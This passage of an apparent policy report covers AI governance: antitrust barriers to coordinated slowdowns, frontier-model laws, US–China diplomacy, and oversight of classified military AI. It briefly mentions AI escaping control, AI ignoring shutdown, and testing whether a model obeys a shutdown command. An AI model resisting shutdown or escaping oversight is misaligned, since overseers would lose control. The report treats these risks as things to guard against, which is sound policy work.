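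Such a framework might be illegal. The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a promise to develop AI more slowly as such an agreement. Courts condemn the most blatant of these agreements without weighing their benefits. They judge the others by their effects on competition and give little weight to public safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

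Fear of such cases can prevent even modest cooperation. Several companies might want to give the government more than 30 days to examine a new model, but any company that did so alone would fall behind its competitors. They would need to agree on a longer period, and Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that antitrust fears would probably stop them. The director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, testified that its members have not even discussed how to counter Chinese developers who train models on the output of American ones.

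A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress on 23 July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect companies that share information or coordinate delays to reduce certain serious risks. These include AI that helps to make biological weapons and AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and solely to reduce those risks, and to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay. The department could still ask a court to stop an abuse. Just Security's account of the bill comes from people who helped to develop it, so it is not neutral, but these conditions would make the bill hard to use as cover for a cartel. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported a separate attempt to get an exemption through Congress.

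Antitrust officials are mostly unconvinced that AI companies need an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere competes with the largest developers, made a similar complaint. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk to Anthropic and Google about safety.

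Sharing a warning about a dangerous flaw is different from agreeing on a release date, however. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the government's 2014 cybersecurity statement, which officials cite as a model, covers technical information about threats and does not necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace. The sceptics are therefore probably right about most safety cooperation, but companies that want to slow down together still have reason to want legal protection. Legislation that set the same pace for everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need an agreement.

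### Sharing the prize

Companies can also make losing a race less damaging. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, such as those above 1 per cent of the world's economic output, a threshold that would now be more than $1 trillion a year. A company gives up little by promising early, when no company knows whether it will win, and the promise would spread the benefits of AI more widely.

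How much an agreement to share the winnings improves safety depends on who gets the money. In the two-team race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled, a capability gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6 give the leader a safety level of 0.5. Suppose the enmity is entirely about money and the winner gives up a quarter of the difference in value between winning and losing. Winning safely is now worth 0.85 instead of 1. If the money goes to the loser, losing to a safe rival is worth 0.55 instead of 0.4. The follower then undercuts the leader's safety level, *s*, only if 0.85(*s* − 0.3) is more than 0.55*s*, so the leader can raise *s* to 0.85. If the money goes to the public, losing is still worth 0.4, and the leader can raise *s* only to 0.57. A windfall clause, which is meant to benefit everyone, would therefore improve safety much less than a direct deal between competitors, but antitrust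 officials would object to the direct deal.

OpenAI made a different promise in its 2018 charter, which was to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the two-team race, a follower that kept such a promise would let the leader take full precautions. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success, and a company that has just fallen behind has a strong incentive to doubt both. The charter left the details to later agreements, and OpenAI has continued to compete with Anthropic.

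### Laws on frontier models

Laws can penalise a company for carelessness even when its rivals are careless too. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all set rules for developers of frontier models:

| | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Largest fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
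| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect models from theft | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

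These laws mostly require companies to disclose information. SB 53 also covers part of the deployment lag, because large developers must summarise for the state the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. None of the three laws limits how fast anyone may advance. A fine of $1 million is small for Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public. The European Commission has a stronger power, because it can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market.

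A company can also comply with a disclosure law without revealing much. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy, and he doubts that regulators could stop a less willing company from gaming its risk reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states and other countries broadly agree on how to regulate frontier models but still differ on definitions and scope.

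The United States has no comparable federal law. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state regulation of AI, arguing that different rules in different states could stifle the industry. Amodei wants a federal law that sets minimum standards and lets states go further.

### The United States and China

An American law would not bind China. Suppose Chinese companies were nine months behind and continued at full speed while American companies slowed to half speed. The Chinese companies would catch up in 18 months. In that time, the American companies would have made nine months of progress and gained nine extra months for safety work, which equals their original lead. Amodei puts that lead at 6 to 12 months at most, so by his figures America could slow down alone for a while, but not indefinitely.

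Chinese developers might also slow down, since they rely partly on American models for training. The Frontier Model Forum's director believes that such copying has helped to cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. If so, slower American progress would leave them less to copy, though they could also do more of their own research. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make it hard for either country to prove that it had slowed down.

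Neither government has accepted the idea. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American hegemony. When Trump signed the accord later that month, he added that there would probably be no second place, and a government that believes this sees little value in shared restraint.

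China and the United States have also disagreed about international rules for AI. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed a declaration on inclusive AI that the United States refused to sign. That July, China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and in September a White House official told the United Nations that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In 2026 China's top diplomat said his government was speeding up work on the organisation, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

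The United States and China have been more willing to talk about accidents. They resumed a dialogue on AI after Trump met Xi Jinping in 2026. In September, when Trump hosted a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help if an AI agent from one country accidentally attacked computers in the other, because the victim might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. It would not reveal a hidden programme, and each government would have to decide whether to believe the other's reports.

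MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, recommend keeping the talks technical. Experts could compare ways of testing models and preventing their misuse without making binding commitments, while diplomats dealt with export controls separately. This avoids the disputes most likely to end the talks, but it leaves out the speed of development, which the two countries most need to agree on if Amodei is right.

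### Military AI and the United Nations

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Support for broader agreements on military AI has since fallen. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the document from the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles, which included thorough testing and human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China both declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but feared restricting themselves while their adversaries did not.

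The United Nations has worked on civilian and military AI separately. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue among governments, and limited both to non-military uses. The United States was one of two countries to vote against the panel's members in February 2026. The panel could give governments a shared view of the risks, as climate scientists do for climate change, but it cannot inspect laboratories or military systems. Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning weapons that select and kill people without human control. Such a treaty would restrict how armies use AI but not how capable their models become.

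### Treaties to limit AI development

Researchers have drafted treaties that would limit development itself. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is among the strictest. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which SB 53 applies, and require supervision of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone who owns more than 16 H100s or their equivalent would have to let inspectors monitor the chips. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and members could respond to a dangerous violation with measures that escalate from trade restrictions to disabling the offender's data centres.

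In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) prefer a conditional treaty. Developers could exceed an agreed compute threshold only if their models, security and management were audited. A network of national AI safety institutes would have authority to pause work it judged too risky. This approach gives up less of AI's benefits if the dangers turn out to be small. However, the institutes would have to recognise a dangerous model before it escaped control, and governments would have to accept the institutes' judgement about a project of national importance.

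The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* envisages a joint American and Chinese pause of a couple of years. Semafor's reviewer compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside self-interest. The group's later *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with American regulation may be better. That would at least test the rules before a government had to trust a rival to follow them.

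Every such treaty needs a way to detect hidden work and a punishment that its members would carry out. MIRI's strongest measures carry the same risk of war as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, though an attack under agreed rules, after inspectors found a violation, would be less likely to surprise anyone. Trade restrictions are safer, but a state that believed superintelligence would let it dominate the world might willingly accept them for a year or two.

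### The price of delay

Some critics object to slowing down even if everyone does it. One of their best arguments comes from Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI can do as much for medicine as he expects, every month of delay will lead to more deaths. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, also warn against giving up cures and cheap robotic labour lightly. They favour preparing now for a possible slowdown, while choosing policies that would do little harm if the risks prove exaggerated.

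Suppose that delaying AI by a year would lead to 5 million deaths because cures would arrive later. That is about 0.06 per cent of the world's population, so counting only lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.06 percentage points. People who put that chance at 10 per cent will easily favour the delay, as long as they think a year of safety work would reduce the chance noticeably. People who put it at one in 10,000 should oppose the delay, because even eliminating the risk would save fewer lives than the delay would lose.

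## How classified AI work can be overseen

Most laws on commercial AI do not cover military work. The EU AI Act exempts systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so a company that sells one general-purpose model to both banks and an army still has duties under the Act. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes "matters relating to national defence". It also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, provided these respect international law.

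American state laws have a narrower exemption. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, but excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Legislators added this exclusion while amending the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, has the same exclusion. OpenAI must therefore still explain how it would stop a model from escaping its control, but it does not have to explain what the Pentagon might lawfully do with that model. Unlawful federal use is not exempt, but state officials have no access to the networks where it would happen.

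### Who can look inside

That leaves the federal government to oversee itself. Congress approves secret budgets and can question officials in closed hearings, but fewer of its members learn about a programme as secrecy increases:

| Type of programme | Who in Congress is told |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classified programme | The relevant committees and their cleared staff |
| Special access programme | The defence committees, in yearly reports and at least 30 days before a new programme starts |
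| "Waived" special access programme | The chair and senior minority member of each defence committee |

The Secretary of War can waive the normal report if he decides that reporting would harm national security. At most about a dozen legislators then have a right to know, and they may have few or no staff to help them assess it. They can object privately or try to cut the money, but they cannot ask an independent AI researcher whether a project is dangerous. Even a determined legislator may drop a question when asked. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into wasteful military spending, stopped asking about a huge plant in Washington State because the Secretary of War requested it. The Manhattan Project was building the plant to make plutonium.

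Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) predicts that Adam Smith and Jack Reed will lead the two armed services committees from January. As the senior minority members, both should already receive notice of waived programmes, so they would mainly gain the power to call hearings. Smith has promised to bring back an investigations subcommittee and to examine contracts with private companies.

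The Pentagon can sometimes proceed without new legislation. It wants a command for drones and other autonomous weapons to be operating by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the project's leaders as writing that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

Inspectors general can audit secret work from inside the government. However, the Secretary of War can block some of the Pentagon inspector general's investigations on national security grounds, and must then tell Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump removed the Pentagon's along with more than a dozen others.

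The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, gave a rare view of military AI in October 2026. It surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to show how common such problems are, and some were at an early stage. But the officials were describing their own work, so they had little reason to exaggerate its problems.

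The Pentagon's independent testing office checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee wants to give the office more responsibility for autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds.

Congress also ordered a Pentagon team to write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess every "major" system by January 2028. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year, and systems still in research are excluded. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the most powerful models might have very few users. Restricting a model to fewer than 500 users a year would therefore keep it out of the required assessments.

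Finally, military lawyers review new weapons to check that they can be used lawfully. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of the lawyers receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That may be enough time to review a net gun or a jammer, but it is short for a system that learned to recognise targets from data, because lawyers need test results to know what it will attack.

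### The rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons dates from 2012. The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve each shot, but can study the area, decide to launch the weapon and let it choose its targets.

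Three senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before its use. Some types are exempt from this review, including certain defences against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an "urgent military need". Under the defence act for 2026, the Pentagon must tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, in an unclassified notice that gives the reason and describes the weapon. The notice may include a classified annex. Earlier acts require a briefing whenever the directive changes and yearly reports on approvals until the end of 2029.

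Outsiders see much less. When a reporter asked in 2023 whether any weapons had been through the new review, the Pentagon would not discuss particular systems, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but found that the directive did not adequately address the ethical and legal dangers.

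The directive also leaves out much of what frontier models do. It does not apply to the CIA or to hacking tools, where a secret government lead is most plausible. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still apply it mainly to drones and missiles, even though the software that picks targets and assigns weapons to them increasingly makes the important decisions. The think tank wants the military to experiment with autonomy faster, but it still wants such software to count as a weapon in its own right.

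In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego questioned whether such a quick revision would endanger American troops, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text seems to be still in force. The Senate committee's draft defence act would write its reviews into law, making them harder to abandon. But the full Senate has not taken up the bill, and Greenberg Traurig notes that it expires on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes a final version first.

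### The 2024 memorandum and the committee on advanced AI

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, issued in October 2024, came with a framework that listed prohibited uses of AI. For example, agencies could not use AI to unlawfully suppress free speech, or remove human control from the steps needed to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They also had to keep inventories of their riskiest uses of AI.

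The White House's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. The new memorandum forbids agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders responsible for compliance. It has no list of prohibited uses comparable to the framework's and does not mention nuclear weapons. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) defends the change by saying that the old memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the American privacy group EPIC, argues that the new one gives agencies little guidance on how to protect people's rights. A more detailed policy and a classified annex were due by September, so there may be stricter rules that the public cannot read. The Senate's draft defence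 act would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and no later president could rescind that ban alone.

The 2026 defence act also ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April. The committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. It has to propose a policy for evaluating and controlling systems that approach AGI, and assess whether rivals are pursuing it. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that the committee existed, though the Pentagon did not have to announce it and may have set it up without public notice. The act gave the committee no staff or money of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues warn that busy officials may hand the work to subordinates with less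 authority.

### What a contract can enforce

A company has the most influence before it signs a contract. On a classified network, the government controls the computers, so the company sees only what the government lets it see and cannot ban a user or withdraw the model as it could on its own servers. Anthropic was in this position with Claude.

A company can still train a model to refuse certain tasks, and these refusals work even when nobody from the company is watching. But a customer that controls the weights may be able to remove the refusals with further training. An appeals court has also accepted that such refusals can make a supplier a security risk.

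The June memorandum further limits companies by requiring that no supplier be able to switch off or alter a system without the government's approval. This is reasonable, because soldiers should not lose a system mid-battle over a disagreement with its maker. But it also means that a company that discovers a dangerous fault may need permission to repair it. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum, a rule that Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) singles out as a key point for suppliers.

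A company that suspected a breach could sue, but it would need evidence that is probably classified. In a 2011 case over the A-12, a stealth aircraft that the Navy had cancelled, the Supreme Court held that if a court cannot decide such a dispute without exposing state secrets, it should leave both sides where they were. A company might therefore get no remedy even if it was right about the breach.

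The public is even less able to check, since Biddle had to sue to get even redacted copies of the 2025 contracts. The government has more access to its suppliers than they have to it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under rules that took effect in September, AI coding services must let designated officials audit how the services are used, and software teams must record which models and versions they used. An inspector general could use such records to work out how an accident happened.

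### Reporting wrongdoing with a clearance

People inside a programme may know that it is breaking its rules long before an inspector does. Employees of intelligence agencies and their contractors can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. Other Pentagon employees, soldiers and contractors can report to inspectors general and Congress through separate channels. Federal rules prohibit retaliation, including revoking a security clearance. None of these channels allows anyone to give classified information to a journalist or an uncleared scientist.

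For AI, the greatest weakness may be the definition of an "urgent concern". It covers serious abuses and breaches of law but excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". If an engineer warns that a lawful project is likely to lose control of its model, officials could treat the warning as a difference of opinion. Courts also generally refuse to decide whether someone deserves a clearance, and an engineer who loses a clearance usually loses the job too.

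Reporting misconduct to inspectors general has a mixed record. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The intelligence community's inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks. It eventually reached Congress and led to Trump's impeachment, and Trump dismissed the inspector general the following year. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, fared worse. He helped the Pentagon's inspector general investigate a wasteful surveillance programme and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, but the case collapsed and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

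California's *SB 53* protects certain staff of frontier AI developers who report dangers to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but a state cannot authorise them to reveal federal secrets. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers nationwide who report serious dangers as well as breaches of law. It does not appear to have become law, and unless it passes it will expire when the current Congress ends in January. Even if it passes, the usual rules on classified information will still apply, so staff with security clearances will need to report classified concerns to someone who is also cleared.

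### Proposals and the military's reply

The military has two main objections to more oversight. The first is that disclosure helps adversaries. If a report revealed that a drone's targeting software fails in snow, an enemy would attack in snow. The second is that oversight causes delay. Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strength of these objections depends on who would receive the information and how detailed it would be.

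**Cleared outside evaluators** could test secret models as METR tests companies' models, but report only to the programme and to Congress. Each extra person could leak, though in a large programme the added risk is small. If a programme has 1,000 staff, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year, adding ten equally reliable evaluators raises the chance of a leak that year from 9.5 to 9.6 per cent. In a programme of 20 people, the same ten would raise it from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent, a larger proportional increase but still a low risk. Evaluators who worked on many programmes would be more attractive to foreign spies, so each should see only a few. A stronger objection is that evaluation could delay a programme, but evaluators can do much of their work while development continues.

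Britain has a similar arrangement for surveillance. Its Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, has a staff of security-cleared inspectors who examine the intelligence agencies' work, and publishes a yearly report that leaves out the most sensitive details. In 2019 the commissioner found that MI5, the domestic security agency, had been handling some intercepted data unlawfully. The finding became public without exposing the operations involved. But people in MI5 had known of the problem for years before telling the commissioner, so even inspectors with wide access can miss what an agency does not show them.

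**Incident reporting inside government** would let one service learn from another's failures. The Senate's draft defence act would create a database of malfunctions, unintended behaviour and near misses. An adversary who stole it would learn a great deal, so the database would need strong protection and the most secret programmes would need separate records. The risk of theft is still a weak reason not to have a database, because engineers who never hear of a fault in one weapon may repeat it in the next.

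**Declassified summaries** would reach adversaries as well as the public, so they need more care. The Pentagon could publish how many autonomous weapons it had reviewed, rejected or exempted each year without describing any of them. American intelligence agencies already publish yearly figures on some kinds of surveillance. Such totals reveal little to an enemy unless the numbers are very small, since a change from zero to one could be informative. The public still wouldn't know whether the reviews were any good, but could see if exemptions had become routine.

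**Safety exchanges between rival states** face the military's strongest objection because they give information directly to the adversary. A government that explained how its model had failed could teach its rival how to attack the model. General methods for testing whether a model obeys a shutdown command are safer to share, because a rival that uses them becomes less likely to cause an accident and learns little about anyone else's weapons. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Exchanging test methods would not require either side to slow down, although some methods would also help a rival build more reliable weapons.
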